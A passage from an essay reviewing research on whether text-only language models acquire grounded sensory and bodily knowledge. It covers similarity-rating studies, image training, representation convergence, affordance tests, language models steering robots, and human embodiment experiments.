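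Together, these cases don't show that a mind needs no senses at all. Language made up for much of what blind people lacked, and for a good deal of what Madeleine lacked, but each of them relied on abilities that somebody else was missing. A mind could therefore manage without any one of these abilities and still need some of the others.

The deciding case would be someone who had never had any sense, including the feeling of their own body. Chalmers knows of no such person and thinks one would very likely never develop the ability to think. If he is right, the reason may be how human brains grow, and it may not apply to a neural network, which developers can train on text from the start.

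## How much about sight, touch and smell can a model learn from text?

A language model trained only on text has none of the senses that helped Kelli, Madeleine or Helen Keller, so it is the closest thing to a learner with only language. Researchers can ask it the questions that psychologists ask people and compare the answers. They can also examine the numbers inside the network to see whether it arranges concepts as people do. The two results may differ, because a model could answer questions about colors well while arranging color words very differently from people.

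*Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2025) cites two early findings. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues showed that text-only models internally arrange color words in a way similar to how people perceive the colors. In 2022 Patel and Pavlick showed that text-only models could extend spatial concepts such as "left" and "right" to new cases. These studies used older models and only a few kinds of concept. Later studies cover more senses, use thousands of human ratings, and compare text-only models with models also trained on images.

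### Comparing two arrangements of colors

Many of these studies use *representational similarity analysis*, a method from neuroscience. It compares two systems by how each one arranges the same items, so the systems need nothing else in common. Here is how it works for four colors, with invented numbers:

1. List every pair of colors. Four colors make six pairs.
2. Ask people how similar the colors in each pair are, from 0 to 1, and average their answers. Written out as a grid, with the colors along both sides, these averages form a similarity matrix.
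3. Get the same six numbers from the model. A researcher can ask it for ratings, or can feed it the color words and measure how close together their internal lists of numbers are.
4. Rank the pairs in each set from most to least similar, and correlate the rankings.

| Pair | People | Rank | Model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange and yellow | 0.75 | 1 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Red and orange | 0.70 | 2 | 0.80 | 1 |
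| Red and yellow | 0.40 | 3 | 0.30 | 4 |
| Red and blue | 0.25 | 4 | 0.40 | 3 |
| Orange and blue | 0.15 | 5 | 0.10 | 6 |
| Yellow and blue | 0.10 | 6 | 0.20 | 5 |

With *d* for the difference between a pair's two ranks and *n* for the number of pairs, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / ( n × (n² − 1) )

Every pair here is one rank off, so the sum is 6 and the correlation is 1 − 36/210, or about 0.83.

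The choice in step 3 matters because ratings show how the model answers, while the internal numbers show how it arranges the concepts. Papers often call both "representations", so a claim about a model's representations may be only about its answers.

The method is also poor at detecting swapped colours. A model that swapped "red" and "yellow" but otherwise agreed with people perfectly would still have a correlation of 0.71 with them. This figure comes from swapping the two words in the people's column and comparing the result with the original. The method compares only relations, so it is limited in the same way as a reader trying to work out from text which side is left.

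### Judgments about sounds, colors and tastes

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate similarity in much this way. For color, they gave the models pairs of the codes computers use for colors. Each request included three human ratings as examples, so that the model would answer with a number. They averaged ten answers for each pair and correlated the averages with human data.

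| What people and models compared | Best correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch of 25 tones | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness of 8 tones | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| 14 colors | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| 10 flavors | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| 12 musical instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The top three can all be described naturally in numbers, as frequency, decibels and color codes. A system that compares numbers sensibly can do fairly well on them, whether or not it has learned anything about hearing or sight. The sound of an oboe and the taste of quinine have no similar description, and the correlations for such qualities are much lower.

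The models did more than subtract one pitch from another, though. Western listeners hear two notes an octave apart as especially alike, and the models' similarity ratings also jumped at exactly that distance. When Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings, it mentioned octaves and ratios. GPT-4 could have learned this from any book on music theory, so the octave effect is a good example of perceptual knowledge that people have written down.

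The model's low consonant score is about as good as the data allowed. When the researchers split their human participants into two halves, the halves' ratings of consonants correlated at only 0.46.

Smell and touch were not among the six. The taste result is the closest to French's questions about bread and wet towels, and it came from an unusually hard test. The human data show how often people mistook one flavor for another, and the ten flavors included salt, a salt substitute and MSG.

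### Abstract words, senses and movements

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, used human ratings that psychologists had already collected for about 4,442 words on 18 scales. Seven scales do not directly concern the senses, such as the one for how exciting a word is. Six measure how much people experience what a word refers to through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or feelings inside the body. Five measure how much they experience it through actions of the foot, hand, mouth, torso or the rest of the head.

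The researchers gave the scales to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and to Google's PaLM and Gemini. At first the models kept answering that they had no body and could not experience anything, so the researchers changed the question from how much "you" experience a thing to how much "human beings" do. This made the question a request for a report about people, which is what Turney thought he was getting from the Web.

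They then checked whether a model agreed with individual people as closely as those people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no sign that the model did worse.

| Kind of scale | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Not directly sensory | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

Only GPT-4, therefore, succeeded on any of the sensory and movement scales. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reports some of the correlations with average human ratings. For how good or bad a word's meaning is, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both had correlations above 0.90. For foot and leg actions, the correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4.

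Xu and colleagues also ran the similarity analysis. They treated each word's ratings as a list of numbers and measured the distance between each pair of lists, so that "pasta" might land near "noodles" and far from "roses". OpenAI's models were only slightly worse on the senses than on the abstract scales, but much worse on movement. Google's were much worse on the senses than on the abstract scales, but no worse on movement than on the senses. The steady fall from abstract to sensory to motor features comes partly from averaging these two patterns. Because this analysis also used ratings, it does not show how the networks arrange words internally.

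Xu and colleagues suggest that movement lags because people describe it less often, or because knowledge of it depends more on having done it. I think the first reason probably explains a good deal of the lag, since hardly anyone writes about what their torso does when they open a door, and Gordon and Van Durme found that people leave out obvious facts like this.

Abstract words seem harder for models than concrete ones, which is odd if text is all a model needs to learn abstract words. In the 2023 version, GPT-4's typical correlation across the scales was 0.56 for abstract words and 0.65 for concrete ones. The 2025 version found no overall difference, though the models may still have done better with concrete words on the sensory scales.

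*The Grounding Gap* (2026) studies abstract words with a different task, repeating two experiments in which people list whatever properties come to mind for a concept. It cites earlier studies in which models could approximate people's ratings, but the free lists from the 21 language models it tested differed greatly and consistently from people's in how they tied abstract concepts to experience. French's smell questions are probably easier for a model than free listing, because they ask for ratings and so specify which sense to consider.

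### Whether the models had seen the answers

All the human ratings that Xu and colleagues used were public before they tested the models, so a model might have been trained on them. In that case, high agreement with the ratings would show only that the model had memorized them. Xu and colleagues repeated some comparisons with other sets of ratings and got similar results, but those ratings were public too.

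Marjieh and colleagues had a better check for memorization. They collected the pitch and consonant data themselves, so the models could not have trained on them. Pitch produced the highest correlation of the six, so memorization cannot explain their best result.

Memorization is also a poor explanation for why the models Xu and colleagues tested did better on some senses and body parts than others. The sensory and movement ratings come from the same published collection, so a model that had memorized them should have done about as well on feet as on hands or eyes. Ratings in the training data could still have raised all the scores, in which case the real gap between models and people is larger than the reported one.

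### What agreement with an average can hide

Despite a correlation of 0.89 for colors, GPT-4 used "turquoise" more broadly than people did. When Marjieh and colleagues asked for the names of 330 color samples, "turquoise" was GPT-4's most common answer for 46 of them and people's most common answer for only 15. A model can judge correctly that turquoise is near blue and far from red and still be wrong about where turquoise stops.

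Comparing a model with individual people also favors the model more than it seems to. A model that tends to give typical answers avoids the mistakes and unusual memories that affect any one person's ratings, so it may agree with a given person better than another person does.

*Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) reports that ratings from four OpenAI models all differed more from people's ratings than people's did from one another, although the larger models came closer.

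Taste and smell are harder to test because most words have little to do with either, and people rate nearly all of them close to zero. A correlation across thousands of words then depends heavily on tiny differences between words like "justice" and "advisor", which have no taste or smell. A fairer test of taste would use foods. Single words can also be ambiguous. A person who sees "bat" alone may imagine the feel of wood or the squeak of an animal, so *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* collected ratings for ambiguous words in context.

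### Teaching a model with more ratings

If models lack this knowledge because nobody wrote it down, training them on a written version should help. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tried this in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini further on human ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on a separate set. Before this training, the model's correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.51 for hand actions to −0.08 for sight.

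The correlation rose above 0.8 on seven of the eleven scales. In the similarity analysis, which again used ratings, the match with people rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Taste improved least, from 0.36 to 0.56. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the near-zero ratings, which they say give the model little to learn from.

Part of the gain may come from learning how people use a 0-to-5 scale. Training on sensory knowledge in a question-and-answer format barely improved the ratings, which suggests that the format mattered a lot. But the improvement carried over between languages. A model trained on Dutch ratings reached 0.58 on English words. It also got somewhat better at rating movement, even though the Dutch ratings covered only the senses, so it probably learned more than the format.

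The extra training data were text, namely numbers typed by people who had tasted, touched and seen the things in question, so the improvement fits the substitute claim.

### What training on images adds

Xu and colleagues compared each company's image-trained model with its text-only one. In the 2023 version of the paper, the correlation for sight was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. For how easily people can picture a word, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.91. The gains were largest on the scales most closely related to sight. How closely a scale was related to sight explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains and 26% of the variation in Gemini's.

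I would not put much weight on the comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because the two models differed in many ways besides images. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat the average of the other two models by 0.15 on color, but by 0.16 on both pitch and taste, and looking at pictures should not help much with those. Xu and colleagues also mention that DeepSeek-V3, a text model, performed comparably to GPT-4. GPT-4o-mini had trained on images too, yet it scored below zero on sight before Wu and colleagues trained it further.

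Comparing matched models gives cleaner evidence. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared image-trained models with the text-only models they were built on. They wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions about the senses, all in words, such as whether frying fish is louder than steaming it, and whether a person's elbows are higher or lower than their hips when they stand with their hands behind their back.

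| Text-only model | Score | Score of the version with image training |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.25% | 41.64% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.96% | 45.64% |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.36% | 51.00% |
| Qwen2-72B | 62.32% | 63.89% |

Images added 2.32 percentage points on average. Moving from the smaller text-only Qwen2 to the larger one added almost 13.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model overall, got 91.63% of the questions about hearing, touch, taste and smell right, compared with 88% for people. On the visual questions it got 60%, compared with 85.2% for people. Models did worst when they had to imagine turning, folding or cutting something, or moving part of the body. For instance, when asked which way the bottom half of a number 3 opens if someone cuts the 3 in half horizontally, Claude chose up instead of left.

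So a model can lag well behind people on smell in one study and beat them in another. People write about which foods smell strong, which is enough to answer a multiple-choice question, but they seldom write about how much of their experience of a word comes from smell. The image-trained models' trouble with sight probably has a similar cause. Captions describe still pictures, and hardly any explain what a 7 looks like after a quarter turn. All the models here date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones that reason at length before answering may do much better on these questions.

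Yang and colleagues also tested the internal numbers that some of the models use to represent words. For 349 sets of three words, such as "sugarless", "unsweetened" and "sugary", they checked whether the numbers for the first word were closer to those for its synonym or its opposite. Guessing would give 50%. The best score was 72.21%, from BERT, a text-only model from 2018, and image-trained versions did no better than the models they were built on. Typical mistakes put "sugarless" closer to "sugary", which has a similar spelling. The test used only the network's last layer, and later work on other models suggests that this may be the wrong place to look.

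Image training can also change how a model uses what it knows. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compared matched pairs of models, with and without image training, on text questions that depend on knowing what is a kind of what. The image-trained models often did better. They had about the same knowledge of the categories as the others but were better at applying it.

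*Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) is the experiment closest to Harnad's proposal. It trained a small model only on text, 10 million words of it, but first used a vision model to set the starting numbers for words that label things in a set of pictures. An otherwise matched model started from random numbers. Traces of the visual starting point lasted to the end of training, and the model that had it did consistently better on a test of what properties objects have. This fits the idea that a few grounded words can help with the rest. The experiment doesn't show whether the effect would survive in a model trained on a million times more text.

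### Whether text and image models arrange the world alike

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that as neural networks improve, their internal representations converge on one shared representation of reality, whether they train on text or images. If that is right, a model would learn as much about the visual world from text as from pictures.

One test used 1,024 pictures and their captions from Wikipedia. For each pair, the researchers found the ten pictures nearest to the picture according to a vision model, and the ten captions nearest to the caption according to a language model. They then counted how many of those ten captions belonged to the ten pictures. Better language models produced more matches.

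*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with far larger collections. The average overlap between vision and language models was 13.5% with 1,024 pairs, but 0.8% with 15 million. Two vision models, or two language models, still agreed on between 35% and 62% of neighbors in the larger collections. In a small collection, the closest match to a picture of a car is any other car, so both kinds of model choose it. In a collection of millions, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make.

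An overlap of 0.8% is still far above chance, and the agreement remained when the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. Text and image models therefore agree about broad categories but disagree about the details within them. Longer captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing description does not fully explain the disagreement.

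In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found a different fault, which is that bigger networks can score higher on similarity measures even when they have nothing in common. One reason is that researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, and deeper networks offer more chances of a lucky one. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each belonged to the wrong picture, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled pairs produced. Most of the apparent convergence in overall arrangement disappeared, but the agreement about near neighbors remained. Koepke and colleagues think this is the same agreement about broad categories.

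Recent work partly restores the claim that better language models come to resemble vision models. Koepke and colleagues found that the trend flattened out for recent models, but Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that it depends on the captions. With detailed captions written by people, a model's score on a test of general knowledge correlated at 0.66 with its resemblance to a vision model, compared with 0.26 for short synthetic captions. The correlation was still 0.59 when the detailed captions were cut to a tenth of their length, so clean descriptions seem to matter more than long ones. The best overlap between a text model and a vision model was a little above 0.3, against about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. The last layer never matched best, which is why Yang and colleagues' word test may understate what the models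 know.

These teams disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the hypothesis claims the strictest kind of agreement, while its evidence comes from counting shared neighbors, which tests one of the weakest kinds. None of this work compares the models with people, and a vision model is only a rough stand-in for a person who can see.

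Wang and colleagues showed that a prompt can change the arrangement inside a text-only model. They gave captions to models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and told them to imagine either seeing or hearing what the caption described. Each model then wrote about 100 more words, and the researchers averaged its internal numbers over that text. The instruction to see moved the arrangement closer to a vision model's and away from an audio model's, and the instruction to hear did the reverse.

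One caption was "Nasi goreng Pattaya", a fried rice dish. Without a cue, the model wrote about where the dish comes from, and the caption's nearest neighbors included a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural center in South Korea. When told to see it, the model described rice, omelette and sauce, and the neighbors were other foods. The effect shrank when the researchers replaced the sensory words with neutral ones. Adding random visual words to the captions made the match worse, so the descriptions had to suit the scene.

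With about a thousand captions, this is again agreement about broad categories, such as food and lizards. The cue also slightly improved the answers. Wang and colleagues asked one of the models 2,334 yes-or-no questions about pictures described to it only in captions, and telling it to imagine seeing the scene raised its accuracy from 64.78% to 67.14%.

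## What evidence would separate grounded from ungrounded understanding?

A model that has read enough about wet streets can describe one accurately, so a correct description doesn't show whether its understanding is grounded. Its words may be connected to rain in some way, or it may have learned only patterns in how people write about rain, and the description would be the same in both cases. Researchers need cases where the two explanations predict different results, but these are hard to find because people write about so much of what they experience. Failures can mislead too, since a system may fail only because it is slow or because the question is in an unfamiliar form.

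### Questions people answer by trying

French thought he had found such cases. Rating a smell draws on memory, but some of the questions he added in 2000, including the finger experiment, require the players to find out the answer on the spot. In another, the interrogator marks an X on the screen and asks each player to put their nose on it. She then knows where a human player's eyes are, and so which parts of the screen fall in each eye's blind spot, where the optic nerve meets the eye and nothing registers. She flashes letters around the screen, and a person can't report the ones that fall in a blind spot. A computer would have to work out which letters a person would miss, and then claim to have missed them.

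French also imagined players holding a hand upright against the nose and leaning forward until the hand touches the screen. Each eye then sees only its own side of the screen, so the interrogator can test whether the player has a brain with a left and a right half.

A person can pass these tests without knowing anatomy because they can try the experiment on their own body. A machine without a body has to know what the body would do. French thought this would take a complete theory of the muscles of the hand, but the machine needs only the result if somebody has already tried the experiment and written it down, as French did when he published the question.

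This problem affects more than his own examples. The interrogator can mark an answer wrong only if she knows what human bodies generally do, and people can write down anything she could learn by polling them. She could stay ahead for a while by inventing new postures, recording what volunteers report, and questioning the machine before publishing the results. A model might still work out some of the answers from what it has read about joints and muscles.

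The main confound is that a system could fail the test just because it has no hands. French chose these quirks because they have nothing to do with thinking. Someone with both hands in plaster can't do the finger experiment but still knows what a finger is. We already know that a text-based system has no hands, so its failure would be little evidence about whether it understands the word "hand". As with French's ratings, nobody seems to have published a controlled trial with a language model.

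### New uses for familiar objects

An *affordance*, a term from the psychologist James Gibson, is what an object lets a given body do with it. A person can sit on a chair, for example, but an elephant can't. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) notes that language models can learn affordances mostly because people write about them. Testing a model on ordinary uses therefore doesn't help distinguish grounded from ungrounded understanding, but testing it on uses that nobody has described might.

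Glenberg and Robertson's *Symbol Grounding and Meaning* (2000) tested this with 18 short scenarios. In one, Mike is walking into a freezing wind and can't afford a scarf, so he covers his face with a newspaper, a matchbook or a ski mask. Students rated how much sense each version made, from 1 to 7.

The rival program was Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA), which turns each word into a list of a few hundred numbers based on the passages the word appears in. It measures how related two words are by the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is close to 0 for unrelated words. Glenberg and Robertson chose the objects so that, on average, LSA's scores did not distinguish the useful ones from the useless ones.

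| Kind of object | LSA cosine with the key word, such as "face" | Students' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual but workable, such as the newspaper | 0.06 | 4.32 |
| Useless, such as the matchbook | 0.06 | 1.31 |
| Usual, such as the ski mask | 0.25 | 6.10 |

(These ratings come from the students who judged how sensible the sentences were before judging how easy they were to picture.)

A second experiment used the same objects in both roles, to address the possible objection that matchbooks are just a sillier choice than newspapers. It makes sense to get down on your hands and knees to scrape beer stains off a floor tile, but not off a ceiling tile. The reverse is true for poking at a piece of gum overhead with a broom. People again told the sensible sentences from the others.

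Glenberg and Robertson argued that readers connect a word to a real or remembered object, work out what actions it allows, and check whether those actions fit together. For example, drying your feet with your glasses makes no sense unless you know that the glasses are a huge novelty pair made of sponge.

The comparison with LSA is less impressive than it looks, because LSA had no chance of succeeding on sentences selected to give it equal scores. The experiment shows that people use information LSA lacks, but not that this information is missing from text. Curt Burgess, who had developed a similar program, made a related objection in *Theory and operational definitions in computational memory models* (2000). He complained that Glenberg and Robertson had tested the programs without giving them the relevant experience, which the students had. The complaint is fair, but it leaves open whether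 a program needs to have handled newspapers, as Glenberg and Robertson's position implies, or only needs to read more.

Later models did read more. Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, gave the scenarios to three language models and measured how unexpected each model found the object:

surprisal = −log₂ p(word)

Surprisal measures how improbable a model finds a word, so a word given a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits and a less probable word has more. If a model is sensitive to affordances, the uses an object allows, "He used his glasses to dry his feet" should produce a higher surprisal than the same sentence with "shirt". GPT-3, which had trained on roughly ten times as much text as RoBERTa, showed this difference, but BERT and RoBERTa did not. GPT-3's surprisal explained 13% of the variation in 123 people's ratings,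 while whether the object would work explained 34%. Jones and colleagues concluded that people use something more than the statistics of text. The trend across models suggested that the gap might close.

The gap has narrowed a great deal since. *Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025) uses 20 new problems, written so that they could not have been in the models' training data. Each problem removes the normal tool and offers several substitutes. Some wrong answers are obviously related to the missing tool, but the right one is not. For example, when there is no glass to carry water in, the choices include a plate, a fork and a swimming cap.

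| | Four options | Nine options |
|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2% | 79.1% |
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 71.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3% | 65.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.0% | 32.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 35.3% |

When prompted to assess each of the four options before choosing, GPT-4o scored 86.0%, statistically indistinguishable from people's score. Its response described a swimming cap as waterproof and able to form a pouch when turned over. GPT-3.5's responses often included the objection that people wear swimming caps on their heads.

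People did better than the models on one problem, which asked how to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife. 80% of people correctly chose a ruler, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o usually chose a peeler because a ruler isn't sharp. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that people may need to have handled such things to know that a thin, hard edge will go through a soft vegetable. But this is one problem out of 20, and they noticed it only after seeing the results, so many more problems like it would be needed to find out whether the gap is real.

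*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on some 14,000 problems that require naming both a useful object and the part that makes it useful. A key can open a sealed box, for instance, because its tip is rigid and sharp. Models often chose a plausible object, but their scores fell by more than 60% when they also had to identify the relevant part and property. They did worse on rare uses than on common ones, as we would expect if they depend on what people have written. However, a language model helped produce the reference answers, so some of the models' apparent errors may be mistakes in those answers. Models given pictures may still propose a plausible use without checking that the part has the right properties, according to *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026).

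Success on these problems is evidence for the substitute claim, at least for the objects they cover. It doesn't show that the model's words refer to those objects. A system could combine written facts about waterproofing and stretching even if its only link to swimming caps were through the people who wrote those facts.

### Robots

Written facts would not be enough to pass Harnad's robot version of the Turing test, which he called the Total Turing Test. The interrogator can see the machine, touch it and hand it things, and it has to be indistinguishable from a person in everything it does. Harnad later placed this test on a scale:

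- *t1* covers "toy" tests restricted to one topic or skill.
- *T2* is Turing's typed conversation.
- *T3* is the Total Turing Test, which adds the abilities of a robot.
- *T4* also requires a matching interior, down to the wiring of the nerves and the color of the blood.
- *T5* requires a match down to the last electron.

A machine that passes T3 can do what it talks about. If somebody asks it for a lemon, it has to find one and hand it over, so observers can check whether it connects the word to the fruit. But T3 doesn't test a text-based system, so passing would show only that a robot with senses can be grounded, which Turney's colleagues never denied.

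No machine is close to T3, but researchers have begun to let general-purpose language models control robots. In *Embodied GPT-5.1*, Spinelli and Martins (2026) used a small two-wheeled robot with a camera. The model received a picture, chose to drive forward, reverse or turn, and then received the next picture. Its task was to find and touch a toy penguin, and it succeeded in four of five trials. Once, the robot drove so far that the penguin left the picture, and the model inferred that the penguin must now be off to the left and turned that way. In the failed trial, the robot got stuck against a table leg, which it had no touch sensors to feel.

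Spinelli and Martins treat GPT-5.1 as a disembodied model acquiring a body for the first time. If they are right, much of what it knew about space carried over without physical practice. But the model had trained on images as well as text, and five trials are very few.

Other results range from very poor to impressive, partly because the tests differ. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), where models controlled a robot on household errands, the best model completed 40% of the tasks and people completed 95%. Every model scored zero on the task "Notice Absence", while every person succeeded.

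*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's score depended as much on the robot and the controls as on the model. None of the models could get a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. When they had to direct a robot arm's movements themselves, they completed at most 5.5% of the tasks. They did much better when a separate network trained to move the robot handled the details. Part of the problem is speed. Balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, and a language model can issue fewer than one, so the researchers paused the simulation while the model was working. So a robot falling over is poor evidence that the model controlling it doesn't know what "fall" means.

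Skills that people can write down as code seem to transfer best. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 program a robot dog to find a beach ball. It completed four tasks in under 10 minutes. Human teams had taken three hours on the same tasks with help from an older Claude model, and six hours without it. But Opus 4.7's program could not nudge the ball back to the start. People steering by hand managed this after some practice, because they could see the ball drift and correct their next push.

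Progress since then has been quick. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes GPT-6 Astra using a cheap robot arm to paint a copy of a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Toloka, a company that sells data for AI, ran a test in which Astra picked out and handled the right object in 90% of trials when it steered from camera images, compared with 30% for conventional control software. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) adds that Astra succeeded only 25% of the time on an easier version, when it chose among preset motions from text descriptions.

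Testing the substitute claim requires comparing the same model on the same job with and without sight. That last comparison comes close, but Toropov changed the available movements as well as the input, so the text may not have caused the worse result.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes another relevant test. Each model practices ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid, then faces new rooms, keeping only the notes and code it wrote. Whatever it learned from having a body has to reach the final test as text.

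### Changing the world or changing the text

A more direct approach is to test what a system's answers depend on. Researchers can change either the world or the text while keeping the other the same, and see which change affects the answers.

For a text-based system, part of the result is certain in advance. Let *W* be the state of the world, *T* the text that reaches the system, and *A* its answer. The world can affect the answer only through the text, W → T → A, and it follows that

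I(W; A) ≤ I(W; T)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another. The answer can't carry more information about today's rain than the text does. But this is no special weakness of computers. The same inequality holds for a person if T stands for the signals in their nerves. What matters is how much the channel carries, and what the system does when the channel goes wrong.

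Suppose a researcher in Ottawa puts a rain gauge in her yard and publishes its readings on a Web page. On a dry day, she uses a garden hose to fake a shower. She asks an offline language model, a program that reads the page, and a friend standing in the yard whether the gauge is collecting water. These are the answers we should expect:

| Hose | Page | Offline model | Program reading the page | Friend in the yard |
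|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Shows 0 mm | Guesses | No | No |
| On | Updates normally | Same guess | Yes | Yes |
| On | She freezes it at 0 mm | Same guess | No | Yes |
| Off | She changes it to 4 mm | Same guess | Yes | No |

The offline model's answer depends on neither the water nor the page. While the page is working, the program's report follows the water, so turning on a hose changes the report. This is the best case for the claim that the program senses the water. When the page and the water disagree, the report follows the page.

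Being fooled doesn't rule out sensing. A person watching a yard on a monitor would also be fooled by an old recording. A fairer test gives the system another way to find out. Suppose a Web page shows a false gauge reading of 4 mm, and a Web agent can check other gauges nearby or ask a neighbor. If it then reports that the page is probably wrong, it is using the page as evidence about water. If it repeats "4 mm" despite what the other sources show, it is only reporting the page's contents. The researcher would have to make sure that nothing else reveals the trick, such as an old timestamp or a question that hints at a fault.

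Berman and colleagues ran tests like this on a simulated robot dog. In one, the model patrols four points while the researchers secretly distort its movement commands, and it has to notice that the dog isn't going where it should. In another, invisible walls block the way to a goal the model can see. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 15% on the invisible walls and its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 3%, although Opus 4.7 was much better at noticing an incomplete turn and correcting it. These models had a camera, but a researcher could run a similar test on a text-based agent by making some of its clicks fail silently and seeing whether it notices.

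Changing a description is a weaker test of grounding than changing what it describes. *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4* (2023) uses passages about, for example, a bundle of thick cloth on a four-foot stick that somebody presses against a spill, and varies one detail, such as replacing the cloth with plastic bags. This is a good way to check whether a model's use of "mop" depends on the right details. It can't reveal grounding, because someone who has mopped floors and someone who has only read about mopping learn of the change from the same sentence.

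### Changing the numbers inside a model

Researchers can also change the model's internal state without changing the world or the text. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in 2022 with one of the models that learn board positions from lists of moves, in this case for Othello, a game in which players flip each other's discs. They first trained a second network, called a *probe*, which was able to work out the position of the discs from the model's internal numbers.

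A successful probe shows that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. "Emergent World Representations" tested for use by changing the internal activations of a model trained on Othello games to match a board with one disc flipped. The model then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board, even for positions that no real game could reach, so it was using something like a board to choose its moves.

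Anthropic's researchers ran a similar test on Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and an internal pattern associated with Texas was active while it computed the answer. When they replaced that pattern with the one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that language models only match strings of words, but they don't settle what the internal states refer to. Othello is an unusually easy case because the rules more or less define the board, and two people could play by mail without a physical one. Texas is harder because an internal state that tracks Texas and one that tracks what people write about Texas would both lead to Austin, and replacing either with its California counterpart would lead to Sacramento. The researchers also chose the label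 "Texas" themselves, by looking at when the pattern is active. Another worry is that a large enough change can push the network into conditions that never arise in normal use.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's selection condition, that training kept a state because of the information it carries, needs a different kind of evidence. An experimenter could train two matched models on the same text, reward one for correct answers and the other for agreeing with popular belief, and then compare the states that training kept in each.

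### Signs of the body in human understanding

All these tests compare machines with people, on the assumption that people's understanding is grounded in their bodies. Part of the evidence for this is that bodies seem to have small effects on reading. The best known is the *action-sentence compatibility effect*, which Glenberg and the psychologist Michael Kaschak reported in 2002. People judged whether sentences made sense by moving a hand toward or away from themselves to press a button. They were faster when the movement matched the sentence, such as moving the hand away for "Close the drawer". This suggested that people understand such sentences partly by preparing the action.

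In 2022 Richard Morey and colleagues, including Glenberg and Kaschak, published a preregistered replication, with the method and analysis fixed in advance. None of the 18 laboratories found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was close to zero.

The researchers tested only one version of the experiment, and there is other evidence that bodies matter, such as activity in the brain's foot area when people hear "kick". But that activity may accompany understanding without contributing to it, and people born without arms understand arm movements well. If a typical reader shows no sign of moving a hand when reading a sentence about drawers, a machine's lack of a hand is a weaker reason to doubt that it understands the sentence.

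The human baseline also varies with language. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (Wang, Chersoni and Huang, 2026) reports 6,400 judgments about "this" and "that" from 320 native speakers of English or Chinese. The two groups used these words differently, even though the words depend on where a speaker's body is and the speakers had similar bodies. English speakers reliably distinguished near things from far ones but had trouble taking another person's point of view. Chinese speakers switched viewpoints easily but tolerated more ambiguity about far things. A model that differs from English speakers on these judgments may have learned from Chinese text.

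### What behavior can't settle

Writing in 2007 about Harnad's grounding problem, Turney separated two views that people often confuse. The stronger view predicts that only a computer with a body could pass the Turing test. The results so far count against this prediction, at least for ordinary interrogators. The other view is that a computer without sensors might pass, but its words would mean nothing to the computer itself. No conversation could refute this view, because it allows that such a computer could converse perfectly.

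Several theories of meaning are out of reach in the same way:

- Searle's argument covers programs inside robots too, so even T3 would not change his mind.
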